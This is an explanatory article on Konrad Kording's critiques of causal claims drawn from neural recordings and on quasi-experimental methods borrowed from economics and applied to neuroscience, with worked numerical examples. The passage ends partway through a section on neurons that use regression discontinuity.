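# Konrad Kording on causal inference in neuroscience and machine learning

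## Why recorded neural activity does not show what causes what

Konrad Kording (born 1973) is a German computational neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania. He earned his doctorate in physics at ETH Zurich, studied how people learn and control movements, and later turned to methods for collecting and analysing large recordings of neural activity. He has since criticised the conclusions neuroscientists draw from such recordings, arguing that a recording, however large, does not by itself show which parts of a brain cause what. He promotes methods from economics that look for causes without a randomised experiment. He also co-founded Neuromatch, a non-profit that runs online neuroscience courses, and the Community for Rigor, which develops teaching material on common research errors, including mistaken causal claims.

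Suppose that neuron Q in a mouse's cortex tends to fire a few milliseconds after neuron P. The causal effect of P on Q is the change in Q's firing that would follow if someone changed P's firing from outside. An outside change, such as a pulse of current that makes P fire, is called a perturbation, or intervention. If Q fires more often after the pulses than without them, P has a causal effect on Q. But Q may instead tend to fire after P because a third neuron, H, excites both and reaches P slightly sooner. H is then a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, and Q would follow P even if no signal passed between them. The mechanism, which is the chain of causes inside the system that produces its behaviour, could run from P to Q or from H to both.

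Researchers can rarely stimulate every cell they want to study, so they often rely on recorded activity alone. Functional connectivity is a statistical dependence between the recorded activities of neurons or brain areas, usually a correlation. Granger causality measures whether one signal's past improves the prediction of another beyond what the second signal's own past allows. Because H affects both P and Q and reaches P first, the two neurons' activity is correlated and P's firing helps predict Q's. Both measures are therefore positive, even though injecting a pulse of current into P would not affect Q.

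Mehler and Kording (2018), in *The lure of causal statements*, group these methods under the name "estimated connectivity" and argue that they all share this weakness. They direct this criticism at brain scans as much as at recordings from single cells.

### A hidden common input

Even if P drives Q, one can always construct a hidden input that copies P's activity and has the same effect on Q, so the recording would look the same without any connection from P. If P has no effect on Q, a suitable hidden input can still drive both cells so that any algorithm reports an interaction. A hidden input can also mask a real connection by inhibiting Q whenever it excites P. Better statistics cannot solve this problem, because different causal arrangements produce the same data.

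The standard remedy is to measure the hidden input. Bridgeford, Caffo and colleagues (2025), in *How causal perspectives can inform problems in computational neuroscience*, explain it with causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The route P ← H → Q is a back-door path, because it begins with an arrow pointing into the supposed cause. A researcher who records H and compares only moments when H was equally active blocks that path. The remedy works if the researcher has blocked every back-door path, an assumption statisticians call "no unmeasured confounding". Bridgeford and colleagues stress that no method can verify this assumption from the data.

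Mehler and Kording argue that finding out whether one cortical neuron affects another may require measuring millions of other neurons, but experimenters record only a few hundred. A brain scanner covers far more tissue, but each signal adds up the activity of many cells, and very different patterns of firing can give the same sum. Nothing suggests that the recorded cells matter more than the rest, so most of what drives any one of them should come from outside the recording. If every recorded pair shares a hidden cause, every causal model is compatible with the data. The statistical methods paper *A shotgun sampling solution for the common input problem* (2013) also describes hidden nodes as perhaps the biggest challenge in inferring connectivity from activity.

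Bridgeford and colleagues are more hopeful, partly because they have other data in mind. One of their cases is an American imaging study of 11,757 children at 21 sites. Parental income, education and most other background variables differ from site to site, so comparing the scanners also means comparing different groups of children. In a case like this, researchers can list the likely common causes from prior knowledge. They can sometimes block a hidden cause by measuring something it acts through. For example, if an unrecorded genetic marker affects the scan only through brain anatomy, it doesn't bias the result once the analysis adjusts for anatomy. Researchers can also estimate how far the remaining hidden causes could have shifted the result. All of this depends on knowing roughly what the important common causes are, and nobody knows that for two arbitrary cortical neurons.

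In *Advancing functional connectivity research from association to causation*, the connectivity researchers Reid, Headley and colleagues (2019) accept that confounding is perhaps the biggest barrier in their field, but argue that adjusting for recorded confounders improves causal inference even when others remain unrecorded. Their simplest tool is partial correlation, the correlation that remains between two signals after removing what the other recorded signals explain. But if cells P and Q both drive a third cell, adjusting for that cell creates a dependence between P and Q where there was none. Reid and colleagues suggest discarding any link that appears in the partial correlation but not in the plain one, though they admit that this rule can fail for more complicated graphs. They consider any narrowing of the set of likely causal graphs to be progress.

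The disagreement is about how much a correlation narrows the possible causal explanations. A correlation is evidence for a connection only to the extent that it would be less likely without the connection. In a network where nearly every pair shares inputs, correlations are likely either way, so seeing one barely changes the odds of a connection. In their own worked example, Reid and colleagues draw a modest conclusion from a significant correlation between two brain regions at rest. They infer that the regions interact, directly or indirectly and in an unknown direction, "and/or" share interactions with other regions, which means a hidden common input could still explain the correlation.

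### What the equations leave open

Mehler and Kording also put the argument in mathematical form. Let x(t) be the list of activities of all N neurons at time t, and let each moment depend linearly on the one before:

x(t) = A x(t−1) + noise

The matrix A has N × N entries, one for the influence of each neuron on each other neuron, and it is what the neuroscientist wants to know. The instruments deliver only K signals,

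y(t) = M x(t)

where M picks out K neurons or, for a scanner, sums over many. The researcher now correlates every signal with every signal one time step earlier. Substituting the equations above, and taking the noise to be unrelated to past activity, one obtains

R = M A V Mᵀ

Here R is the table of measured correlations, Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped, and V is the covariance of x, which describes how the activities of all N neurons vary together. Connections that touch neither recorded signal can change R through V.

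The table R has K² entries, so it supplies K² equations for the N² unknowns in A. This leaves about N² − K² dimensions along which A can change without altering the measured correlations. With N = 1,000 neurons and K = 2 signals, A has 1,000,000 entries and R has 4, which leaves 999,996 dimensions undetermined. Recording 200 of the 1,000 neurons would still leave 960,000. Longer recordings and more subjects make the estimates of R's entries more precise but don't add equations.

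This count uses a single time lag. Each further lag adds another K² equations, but these still do not determine the direct influence between the two recorded neurons. One can replace the activities of the 998 hidden neurons with mixtures of their own activities and the two recorded ones, and adjust A and the noise to match, without changing the recorded signals at any lag. The mixtures have N(N − K) = 998,000 free parameters, and many of them change that direct influence. To rule those out, a researcher needs other knowledge, for instance that the noise in each neuron is independent of the noise in all the others.

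Perhaps nobody needs A in such detail. Physicists predict the behaviour of a gas from its temperature and pressure without following the molecules, and averages over many neurons might likewise suffice. Mehler and Kording reply that neurons, unlike molecules, are not interchangeable. Each neuron interacts with a largely fixed set of partners, and cells with very different response properties sit side by side within one voxel, the small block of tissue that a scanner measures as a unit. They add that the simulations that seem to support averaging generate activity with few dimensions and then recover those dimensions. They know of no study in which an average adequately described a network that computes as a brain does. These arguments put the burden of proof on those who favour averaging, but they do not settle the matter. It is still sensible to ask whether stimulating one region would change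 another, and the averaging view would pass a real test if the answer did not depend on which cells in the first region were stimulated.

### Two brain states

A confounder can reverse the apparent sign of a connection as well as invent one. Mehler and Kording show this with Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups reverses a relationship that holds within each of them. Suppose an animal alternates between two levels of attention (this example uses invented numbers but has the same structure as the paper's). In one state, neuron P fires about 20 times a second and neuron Q about 5; in the other, P fires about 5 times and Q about 20. Within either state, P excites Q, so every two extra spikes from P bring one extra spike from Q. Someone who pools the recordings without knowing about the states sees that Q fires less when P fires more, and wrongly concludes that P inhibits Q.

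More data from the same two neurons would make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer. Knowing the animal's state of attention would fix the analysis, but attention is only one of the things that vary in a brain from minute to minute. Even the primary visual cortex carries signals related to the animal's movements.

### What the simulations add

Mehler and Kording concede that their case does not rest on data, because nobody knows the true wiring of a complex brain well enough to check an algorithm against it. They simulated networks of different sizes, where the wiring was known and each connection was either present or absent. When they used the correlations between neurons to estimate causal strength, the reconstruction worsened rapidly as the networks grew. This is evidence against treating raw correlations as connections, but weaker evidence against methods that adjust for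 other neurons, which the simulation did not test.

They also cite a study in which leaving 20% of the neurons out of the recording cut the quality of reconstruction from 100% to 70%, where chance would give 50%. The only reference beside the claim is to a 2018 article by Karbasi and others, but that drop does not appear in an earlier manuscript of the article, *Learning Neural Connectivity from Firing Activity*, and 50% is not the natural chance level for the measures used there. Karbasi, Salavati and Vetterli took simulated spikes from 1,000 neurons, deleted the spikes of some of them, and tested how well their algorithm sorted the connections among the rest into excitatory, inhibitory and absent. They call the algorithm "quite robust" with up to roughly three hidden neurons for every ten visible ones. It missed more connections as the hidden share grew, but those it reported remained fairly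 accurate. The 70% figure may come from the published version or from some other study, and it should carry little weight until someone traces it.

In the same manuscript, Karbasi and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the right types of connection despite hidden neurons, provided that the hidden neurons fire independently of one another and that their connections onto the recorded cells average out to zero. Hidden input then behaves like noise. The number of hidden cells, which Mehler and Kording stress heavily, is therefore not quite the right measure of the danger, because a few inputs shared by many cells can ruin an estimate that a million inputs with cancelling effects would barely change. Karbasi and colleagues call independence probably their strictest assumption, and it is hard to accept for the cortex, where unrecorded neurons constantly excite and inhibit one another.

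### The words and the models

Mehler and Kording attribute part of the problem to vocabulary. "Connectivity" implies a connection between two places, "flow" implies that something moves, and "causality" implies cause and effect, yet the measures behind these terms are all functions of correlations. They would prefer plainer names, such as "improvement in predictive power" for Granger causality and "interregional signal correlations" for much of the rest. In a Google Scholar search for 2000 to 2017, more than 15% of the articles that contained the word "neuroscience" also mentioned functional connectivity. Some researchers who use these methods then write about stimulating a network to control it or interfering with it to treat a disease, which makes sense only if the links are causal. Mehler and Kording also blame the journals, where researchers who only describe correlations risk being accused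 of collecting meaningless facts.

Mehler and Kording also criticize Kording's own earlier work. In 2008 he, Ian Stevenson and two colleagues wrote, in *Inferring functional connections between neurons*, that such methods had "revealed a great deal about the interactions between cortical and subcortical structures". Mehler and Kording now hold that the four had grounds to say only that a model can predict one neuron's activity well from the activity of others. The 2008 article named unobserved common input as a potential confound but still used causal language. Mehler and Kording find the same inconsistency among other statistically minded authors. Anil Seth, a pioneer of Granger causality in neuroscience, has stated publicly that the measure does not indicate causality in the everyday sense that doing one thing would make another happen.

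Dynamic causal modelling is harder to criticise because its users state their assumptions. They specify a few brain regions, the possible connections among them and the points where a stimulus, which serves as a perturbation, enters. They then compare how well different versions of the model account for the recorded signals. Mehler and Kording object that this only selects the preferred model within a chosen class, and that a larger class can reverse the result. Proponents of the method have themselves described the "missing region" as a potentially deep confound. Reid and colleagues credit these models with being clear about what they estimate, though they too find many of the assumptions unrealistic, such as the restriction to a small subset of regions. Stating the assumptions lets a critic see where a conclusion might fail, but it does not remove the confound created by a missing region.

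Barack and colleagues (2022) point out that neuroscientists use the word "cause" in several senses. In the literature on connectivity, Reid and colleagues mean that an event in one piece of neural tissue was necessary for an event in another, whereas researchers who study brain damage usually mean that a region is necessary for some mental ability. Mehler and Kording mean what would happen under a perturbation, and their argument applies only to claims in that sense. Authors who mean something else can avoid the criticism by saying so. But few of the sentences that Mehler and Kording quote from the literature include such a clarification, and many readers will take words like "promote" and "mediate" to describe what an intervention would do.

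### When recordings can be enough

Mehler and Kording allow some exceptions. If connections are sparse and the recording is fast enough, a signal only has time to travel from one neuron to another by the direct route, so the timing removes the confounding. Wakhloo and Mizera (2026) develop this idea into a theory in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*. They split the correlation between two neurons into contributions from direct connections, two-step paths and longer paths. Every synapse and every receiving cell smooths the signal, so fast fluctuations fade with each step. In one standard neuron model, the contribution of a direct connection shrinks with frequency f as f to the power −1.5. Input that two cells share from outside the network has to pass through a synapse onto each of them, and its contribution shrinks as f to the power −3. At ten times the frequency, the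 direct contribution is about 32 times weaker and the shared one is 1,000 times weaker. At high enough frequencies, the remaining correlation therefore comes mostly from the direct connection.

Wakhloo and Mizera tested the method on a simulated network of 1,000 neurons in which each cell received about 100 inputs. They recovered the direct connections among 200 of the cells from 5.6 hours of those cells' spikes, without using the activity of the other 800. This result is consistent with the counting argument, which allows for the kind of outside knowledge they rely on: that each connection acts only after a delay, that fluctuating external inputs are independent across cells, and that the network stays in a steady, unsynchronised state. An animal whose attention switches back and forth would violate the last condition, although they suspect that the method tolerates collective changes if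 these are slow enough. So far the evidence comes from theory and simulation, and they say a later paper will apply the method to recordings from real tissue. The method does not help with functional brain imaging, because the blood-oxygen signal is far too slow.

The other exception is a nervous system small enough to record completely. Mehler and Kording name the worm *C. elegans* (302 neurons), the sea slug *Aplysia*, the larval zebrafish and, outside biology, the microprocessor. When every unit is recorded, the neural confounders become observable, and researchers can check an algorithm's output against the known wiring or the effect of a drug. Even then, Mehler and Kording expect the problem to remain very hard at scale, because limited time resolution reintroduces some confounding and strongly coupled circuits produce additional systematic errors.

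For ordinary recordings from large brains, they recommend perturbing the tissue directly. They also have some hope for quasi-experiments, which use nearly random variation that the researcher did not create. But researchers would first have to justify the extra assumptions about the brain and show in simulation that the method works when those assumptions hold.

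## Quasi-experiments: the 2018 paper and the methods it takes from economics

Kording published a fuller case for quasi-experiments in the same year as his criticism of connectivity research. In *Quasi-experimental causality in neuroscience and behavioural research*, Marinescu, Lawlor and Kording (2018) start from the randomised controlled trial, the standard way to measure a causal effect. Chance decides who gets the treatment, so any other differences between the treated and untreated groups, including unmeasured ones, are due to luck. But many trials would be impractical or unethical. Researchers can't randomly assign children to leave school early, for instance. Economists constantly face this problem, and over several decades they have developed ways to estimate effects without a trial. Marinescu is an economist, and the three argue that neuroscientists and behavioural researchers could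 adapt these methods.

A quasi-experiment relies on nearly random changes in the supposed cause that the hidden common input did not affect. Researchers therefore do not need to record that input, as they would to adjust for confounders.

Liu, Ungar and Kording (2021) describe three such designs in *Quantifying causality in data science with quasi-experiments*. Tony Liu, who was Kording's doctoral student, later adapted most of the article into *Worksheet 5*, an exercise for a university course.

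### Regression discontinuity

A regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a threshold that decides who receives a treatment. In the classic example, from 1960, American pupils who reached a minimum score on a national test received a Certificate of Merit, and researchers wanted to know whether it helped them win scholarships. Able pupils win more scholarships anyway, so comparing everyone who had a certificate with everyone who didn't would exaggerate its effect. But pupils one mark above and one mark below the cutoff are much alike, and the luck of a single guess could have put either of them on the other side.

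The researcher fits one line relating test score to scholarship money below the cutoff and another above it. The gap between the two lines at the cutoff is the estimated effect. The researcher also has to choose a bandwidth, the maximum distance from the cutoff at which pupils are included. Widening the band adds pupils but makes the groups less comparable, and if the true relationship is curved, two straight lines can show a gap at the cutoff where there is none.

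The design assumes that nothing else relevant jumps at the cutoff and that people cannot precisely choose their side of it. Researchers can partly test both assumptions. If parental income also jumps at the cutoff, the two groups are not comparable, and if suspiciously many pupils score just above it, some of them probably controlled their scores. The test score can be strongly confounded with later success without undermining the design, because the comparison is only between pupils with nearly the same score.

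Doctors create many thresholds of this kind. One study in *Worksheet 5* concerns HIV patients, whose eligibility for antiretroviral drugs depended on their count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. The count varies from one blood test to the next, so patients just above and just below the threshold should be similar. A difference in their death rates is therefore evidence about the drugs' effect.

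Tony Liu also describes a case in which comparing people on either side of a cutoff would not isolate the effect of grant money on a young scientist's career. The US National Institutes of Health funds grant applications up to a published cutoff, and scientists who know that they narrowly missed it may work harder afterwards. The comparison would correctly measure the effect of narrowly winning rather than narrowly losing, but that effect includes the reaction to losing as well as the effect of the money. Checking the scientists' earlier records would not reveal this problem, because the two groups could have been identical on the day of the decision.

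A valid threshold does not protect against noise either. In the blog post *No, I don't believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis that* (2020), a statistician rejects a published finding that winning a close election adds 5 to 10 years to a US governor's life. The jump was statistically significant and, according to the article, robust. The statistician objects partly on common-sense grounds, since a lifetime of smoking shortens life by roughly ten years. Because lifespans vary by decades and close elections are few, only a very large estimate could have reached significance, and such an estimate would greatly exaggerate any small true effect.

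### Difference-in-differences

Often a whole group receives a treatment at once, with no threshold to exploit. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. The standard example is New Jersey's 1992 minimum wage rise. Employment in the state's fast-food restaurants could have changed that year for other reasons, such as a recession, so David Card and Alan Krueger subtracted the change in neighbouring Pennsylvania, which had not raised its minimum wage, from New Jersey's.

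In an invented example, a clinic introduces a memory training programme. Its patients' average score on a memory test rises from 20 to 26, while the average at a clinic without the programme rises from 18 to 21. The treated group gains 6 points and the untreated group 3, so the estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 points. Looking only at the treated clinic would give 6, and comparing only the two clinics' final scores would give 26 − 21 = 5.

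The estimate of 3 depends on parallel trends, the assumption that the treated patients would also have gained 3 points without the programme. If they would have gained 5, perhaps because they were recovering from more recent injuries, the true effect is only 1. Researchers usually check whether the two groups' scores moved in parallel before the programme began. Different earlier trends are a clear warning, but matching ones do not prove the assumption, because nobody can observe how the treated patients would have progressed without the programme.

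The assumption also depends on the scale of measurement when the groups start at different levels. The untreated clinic's score rose by one sixth. If the treated clinic's score would have risen by the same proportion without treatment, to about 23.3, the estimated effect shrinks to 2.7. The two scales give similar estimates here, but the difference grows with the gap between the starting levels, and the test scores alone are not enough to determine which scale is right.

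Another danger is spillover, where the treatment also changes the comparison group, as when patients move to the clinic with the programme or Pennsylvanians take jobs in New Jersey. Medical researchers have used the design to study limits on the working hours of trainee doctors, comparing death and readmission rates in teaching hospitals with those in hospitals that have no trainees. That comparison would fail if, say, teaching hospitals had begun to admit sicker patients around the same time.

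### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable is as good as random and affects the outcome only through the cause being studied. *Real world data and data science in medical research* includes a surgical example. When doctors replace a heart valve through a catheter, they can insert a device meant to catch debris before it reaches the brain. Doctors may choose the device for patients at higher risk of stroke, which would confound a direct comparison. But hospitals differ in how much they favour the device, and a patient's hospital can serve as the instrument.

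Let T be 1 for patients who get the device and 0 for the rest, let Y be 1 for patients who have a stroke, and let U stand for everything else that affects strokes. If the device changes the risk by β, then Y = βT + U. Now compare the averages in hospitals that favour the device with those in the other hospitals, writing Δ for each difference:

ΔY = β ΔT + ΔU

If the instrument is independent of the other causes of stroke and has no other route to the outcome, ΔU is zero, and

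β = ΔY / ΔT

The estimate is the instrument's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the cause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hospitals favouring the device use it in 70% of operations and have a stroke rate of 2.0%, while the others use it in 30% and have a stroke rate of 2.4%. The estimated effect of the device is −0.4 percentage points divided by 0.4, or a stroke rate one percentage point lower. For instruments with many values, researchers usually compute the estimate with two regressions, first predicting the treatment from the instrument and then relating the outcome to the predicted treatment.

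The formula also shows why the instrument must be relevant, meaning that it changes the treatment substantially. Any violation of the other assumptions produces an error of ΔU / ΔT. If the hospitals that favour the device also have better surgeons, who prevent strokes in 0.1% of patients, the error is 0.25 percentage points. If hospital preference changed the use of the device by 5 percentage points instead of 40, the same surgeons would cause an error of 2 percentage points, twice the size of the effect.

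Relevance is easy to check, since T and the instrument are both in the data. Independence is partly checkable: if patients at the two sets of hospitals differ in age or previous illness, they probably differ in unmeasured ways too. Other routes to the outcome are harder to exclude. Researchers can test an outcome that the treatment could not affect, and a difference there would suggest that another route exists, but mostly they have to argue from knowledge of the setting. Weather is a popular instrument because it is plausibly random. A behavioural scientist might use temperature to study whether exercise improves mental wellbeing, but seasons can affect mood directly, and people who exercise indoors may ignore the temperature.

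Genes are often better candidates. Medical researchers have estimated the effect of HDL cholesterol on heart disease using inherited variants that change HDL levels. Parents pass on their variants more or less at random, so a person's diet or income does not determine which ones they get. A variant that also changes another blood fat would still break the assumption.

### What accurate prediction leaves out

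Liu, Ungar and Kording wrote their article for data scientists, many of whom build models that predict outcomes and then want to act on the predictions. They illustrate the danger of doing so with a well-known medical case. A model trained on hospital records found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The prediction was accurate because doctors regarded asthma as dangerous and gave these patients more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have deprived patients with asthma of the care that was keeping them alive.

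They also think that machine learning can help with quasi-experiments. Normally, a researcher has to happen to know about a rule to find a usable threshold. In his doctoral thesis, *Improving Observational Causality Using Machine Learning* (2024), Liu developed a method that searches data for regression discontinuities, and tested it on medical insurance claims from more than 60 million patients. *Mining Causality* (2024) proposes asking language models instead. The researcher tells the model to play someone who decides on a treatment and to list the eligibility criteria, each of which may have a threshold.

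Either search can find places where treatment changes abruptly, but it can't determine whether the people on each side are comparable. A search through thousands of variables will also find some jumps that are due only to chance. In *Worksheet 5*, Tony Liu warns against looking for data that fit a design without examining the assumptions behind it, and automated search makes that mistake easier to commit.

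Learning methods can also strengthen an instrument. Temperature might have little effect on exercise on average but a large one on very hot days, and a flexible model can use that pattern, which a straight line would miss. According to *Mostly Harmless Machine Learning* (2020), the flexible model requires stronger assumptions. With a straight line, the instrument only has to be uncorrelated with the other causes of the outcome. A flexible model can use any pattern in the instrument, so the other causes must have the same average at every temperature.

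### Whom the estimates describe

Even a flawless quasi-experiment measures the effect on only some people. In the invented surgical example, 30% of patients would get the device at either kind of hospital and another 30% at neither (assuming that no patient would get it only where doctors disfavour it). The estimate describes the remaining 40%, whose treatment depended on where they went. The HIV comparison describes patients near the CD4 threshold, and difference-in-differences describes the group that received the treatment. This matters less when a decision concerns the same people. The HIV estimate is useful to a health ministry considering a small change to the threshold, but it is a poor guide to treating everyone at diagnosis. Randomised trials have a similar limitation, since their volunteers may not resemble other patients.

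These designs also waste data. The web textbook chapter *Quasi-Experimental Methods* says that getting cleaner variation usually means using less of the data. A regression discontinuity discards cases far from the cutoff, and an instrumental-variable estimate uses only the variation in treatment that the instrument causes. If half of the patients in the surgical example went to each kind of hospital, the estimate would be about as precise as a direct comparison using only 16% of them. This loss of precision is worth accepting if the direct comparison is badly confounded, because adding patients does not reduce bias.

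Calling a study a "quasi-experiment" can make it seem more credible than it is. Renson and Westreich (2025), in *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?*, observe that readers tend to trust such studies more than other observational research, although the literature is unclear about which studies qualify. Under one definition they discuss, the assumptions have to be uncontroversial, so a difference-in-differences study with doubtful parallel trends would not qualify. Kording's own papers vary in what they count as a quasi-experiment. A glossary in a 2024 review he co-wrote includes any study in which "naturally occurring events" determine the treatment, and gives the participants' choice of school as an example. That choice is far from random, because families choose schools for reasons that also affect how their children do.

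### Comparing several methods

*Causal inference on human behaviour*, the 2024 review by Bailey, Jung and colleagues, is more cautious than Kording's earlier advocacy. Its main argument is that fixing one problem often worsens another. Suppose researchers want to know whether happiness improves health, and they adjust for sleep quality. They need the adjustment if poor sleep reduces both happiness and health. But happiness may also improve health by improving sleep, and then the adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure. If both are true, the estimate is wrong with or without the adjustment.

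Comparing siblings involves a similar trade-off. It removes many differences between families that would confound the effect of schooling on earnings, but siblings influence each other's education. If one sister's extra years at school also help the other earn more, the difference between their earnings understates the benefit.

Experiments can have a version of this problem too. Bailey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-handed" when it changes other causes of the outcome along with the intended one. For example, a programme meant to make people happier might also motivate them to look after their health. Researchers could still measure the programme's effect by assigning people to it at random, but they couldn't conclude that happiness was responsible. This is the instrumental-variable problem again, because assignment to the programme is an instrument that affects the outcome by a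 route other than happiness.

Bailey and colleagues therefore recommend triangulation, which means estimating an effect with several methods that have different weaknesses and looking for an explanation that fits all the results. They cite researchers who worried that estimates of the effect of corporal punishment on children's later antisocial behaviour were biased, and so ran the same kind of analysis on grounding and psychotherapy, which nobody expected to make children more antisocial. If psychotherapy also appears harmful, that is probably because troubled children receive more of every intervention.

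In a more ambitious example, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin used only the control group of a randomised experiment in Mexico to build a model of how families decide whether to send their children to school. They then showed that the model predicted how much a subsidy raised attendance in the treated group. This is strong evidence for the model because the prediction could easily have failed.

Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between methods is weaker evidence when the methods err in the same direction. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. If a regression discontinuity and an instrumental variable give different answers, one of them may be biased, or each may be correct for a different group of people. Triangulation is most useful when the competing explanations predict different results in a new study.

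### How far the methods have spread

Economists use these designs routinely. In *Why panel data, and why it’s hard*, Xu cites a count by Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham in which more than a fifth of National Bureau of Economic Research working papers used difference-in-differences, broadly defined. Psychologists still make too little use of natural experiments, according to Grosz and colleagues (2024).

There seems to be no comparable count for neuroscience, and the available signs suggest limited uptake. The tables in *Worksheet 5* list 13 example studies, two of them labelled as neuroscience. Kording is an author of both, and neither uses difference-in-differences. This is weak evidence because the tables are teaching examples rather than a survey, but Kording's former student would probably know of prominent cases from other laboratories.

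Part of the difficulty may be that schools and hospitals write down their rules, whereas neuroscientists have to find thresholds and sources of randomness inside the tissue. In a National Institutes of Health grant application listed in the grants database Grantome, Kording and his collaborators proposed to look for them. They reason that if a random event directly affects only one neuron, any other neuron whose activity correlates with the event must be responding, directly or indirectly, to that neuron.

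## Finding causes in neural circuits, and how Kording teaches it

Neuroscientists can choose at random which stimulus an animal receives, so they do not have to rely only on randomness inside the tissue. Suppose a mouse hears a tone on a random half of trials, and the tone makes it more likely to lick a water spout. Comparing the trials with and without the tone measures the tone's causal effect on licking and on any neuron the experimenter records. It does not show whether the neuron mediates the effect on licking, that is, whether it is a link in the causal chain from the tone to the licking.

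Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, argue that most of systems neuroscience wants to show mediation and that its usual experiments can't. Let s be the stimulus, r the neuron's activity and b the behaviour. If the stimulus can affect the behaviour only through r, then

effect of r on b = Cov(s, b) / Cov(s, r)

where Cov stands for covariance. This is the instrumental-variable estimate, with the stimulus as the instrument. If the tone raises the neuron's rate by 10 spikes per second and the chance of licking by 40 percentage points (invented numbers), each extra spike per second adds 4 points.

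But the tone also affects many neurons that nobody recorded, and any of them may influence licking. If they account for g of the 40 points, the recorded neuron's true effect is (40 − g)/10 points per spike, which is zero when g is 40. The data look the same whatever g is, so more trials won't reveal it.

Jones and Kording think the field's vocabulary hides this gap. Saying that a neuron "encodes" or "represents" a sound suggests that another part of the brain reads the code and acts on it, which is a causal claim. They include their own papers in this criticism. Engineers who use brain activity to control a prosthetic arm can ignore the problem because they only need the activity to predict the intended movement.

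They consider a claim of mediation more believable when several findings support it. The neurons' activity should relate to both the stimulus and the behaviour, silencing the neurons should abolish the behaviour, and activating them should produce it. The same activity should be absent from parallel pathways. They call such experiments beautiful and rare, and generally not feasible in mammals.

### Light that reaches too many neurons

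Optogenetics seems to offer the necessary control. Researchers make neurons produce light-sensitive proteins, so that a flash of light makes the cells fire. The light usually comes from an optical fibre and spreads through the tissue. In *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* (2023), Lepperød, Stöber, Kording and colleagues calculated how far the effect reaches. At twice the distance from the fibre, the light is roughly a quarter as intense, but there are four times as many neurons. The current that the light produces in each cell falls more slowly than the intensity, so the total activation is greater at 500 micrometres from the fibre than at 100. Published measurements of firing at different distances showed the same pattern.

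Suppose a pulse makes neurons A and B fire together, and only B excites neuron C. C will tend to fire after A, so a researcher who looks only at A and C may conclude that A drives C. Although the pulse's timing is random, it can't serve as an instrument for A's effect on C, because it also affects C through B. Weaker pulses don't solve this, because they still change the voltage of many distant cells, some of which fire. The smaller response also makes real effects harder to detect.

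Two-photon stimulation can target individual cells, though Lepperød and colleagues note that it requires holding the animal's head still. Even when a pulse targets a single neuron, it may raise that neuron's chance of firing only from 20% to 30%. The difference in outcome between trials with and without the pulse would then be a tenth of the effect of a spike. The instrumental-variable formula corrects for this by dividing that difference by 0.1, the increase in the probability of firing.

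### Learning from the pulses that fail

After a neuron fires, it is refractory for a few milliseconds. At first no pulse can make it fire again, and then it is only harder to excite. If a pulse arrives just after A has fired, B and the other cells respond as usual but A stays silent. If C responds less to these pulses than to others, that is evidence that A helps to drive C. Lepperød and colleagues use the nearly random timing of pulses relative to A's firing as their instrument.

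For each pulse, let Z be 1 if A fired in the two milliseconds before it, X be 1 if A fired in response, and Y be 1 if C fired shortly afterwards. Let ΔX and ΔY be how much higher the averages of X and Y are when A had not just fired (Z = 0) than when it had (Z = 1). The estimate is then

ΔY / ΔX

A simpler model with continuous quantities shows why this is better than ordinary regression. Let Z be random variation that affects only A, and let U be input that A and C share. They are independent and each has variance 1. Suppose that

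X = Z + U
Y = 0.5X + U

so the true effect of X on Y is 0.5. Regressing Y on X gives Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = (0.5 × 2 + 1) / 2 = 1.0, because the regression attributes U's influence to X. The instrument gives Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, X) = 0.5 / 1 = 0.5, which is correct.

An imperfect instrument can still help. If Z and U have a covariance of 0.2, regression still gives 1.0, while the instrument gives 0.8 / 1.2, or about 0.67, which cuts the error by two thirds.

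Refractoriness is an imperfect instrument. A neuron is more likely to have just fired when the whole network is active, and C is then more active too. Lepperød and colleagues therefore add a difference-in-differences step, which subtracts C's activity in the time window just before the one where they look for a response. The spike that made A refractory may also have excited C, which gives the instrument a second route to the outcome. The subtraction removes this influence only if it is equally strong in both windows. If A has no influence on C, its earlier spike had none either, so this flaw mainly affects estimates of connection strength.

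### How the method performed

In a simulation of the three-neuron example, ordinary regression and the standard cross-correlation method both wrongly indicated that A influenced C. The refractory instrument alone gave an estimate of A's effect slightly below zero, and adding the subtraction brought the estimate to about zero. The combined method also correctly showed that B drives C.

Lepperød and colleagues then simulated larger networks, stimulating five neurons in each. In a network of 200 neurons, the combined method estimated excitatory connections more accurately than the alternatives when the shared excitatory input was moderate, but its errors grew as that input became stronger. Across 480 networks that varied in size, connection strength and stimulation strength, it had significantly lower errors than every other method they tried. Errors also grew with the share of neurons that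 the light reached, which is a limitation because the method is meant to deal with light that reaches many neurons.

It did worse with inhibitory connections, where ordinary regression with the same subtraction was more accurate. Lepperød and colleagues were surprised by how hard these connections were to estimate. They suggest that an inhibitory neuron's effect can be seen only when its target would otherwise have fired, which is rare.

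The estimates needed about a million pulses to settle, or nearly 14 hours of continuous stimulation at the simulated average of one pulse every 50 milliseconds. In eLife's public reviews of an earlier version of *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, one reviewer therefore doubted that the method was practical. The researchers agreed that it was unsuitable for large systems, but replied that under a better measure of error the instrument could help after a few thousand pulses, which would take minutes.

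Nobody has yet shown that the method works on real recordings. Lepperød and colleagues knew of no suitable data, because a test would need short, strong pulses at random times and separate stimulation of single cells to check the method's answers. They also assume that neurons combine their inputs roughly linearly, which they say is largely untested. They suggest stimulating a cluster of about ten neurons as a realistic next step. If natural refractoriness is not random enough, a strong burst of light beforehand might randomize the cells' timing.

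### A threshold inside the neuron

The credit assignment problem is to work out which neurons were responsible when an animal does well or badly. A neuron that fires during successes may only share inputs with the neurons that produced them. In *Neural spiking for causal inference and learning*, Lansdell and Kording (2023) propose that a neuron could use regression discontinuity to estimate its own effect. It fires when its input pushes its voltage past a threshold, so it could compare outcomes when the input was just strong enough to make it fire with outcomes when the input was just too weak.

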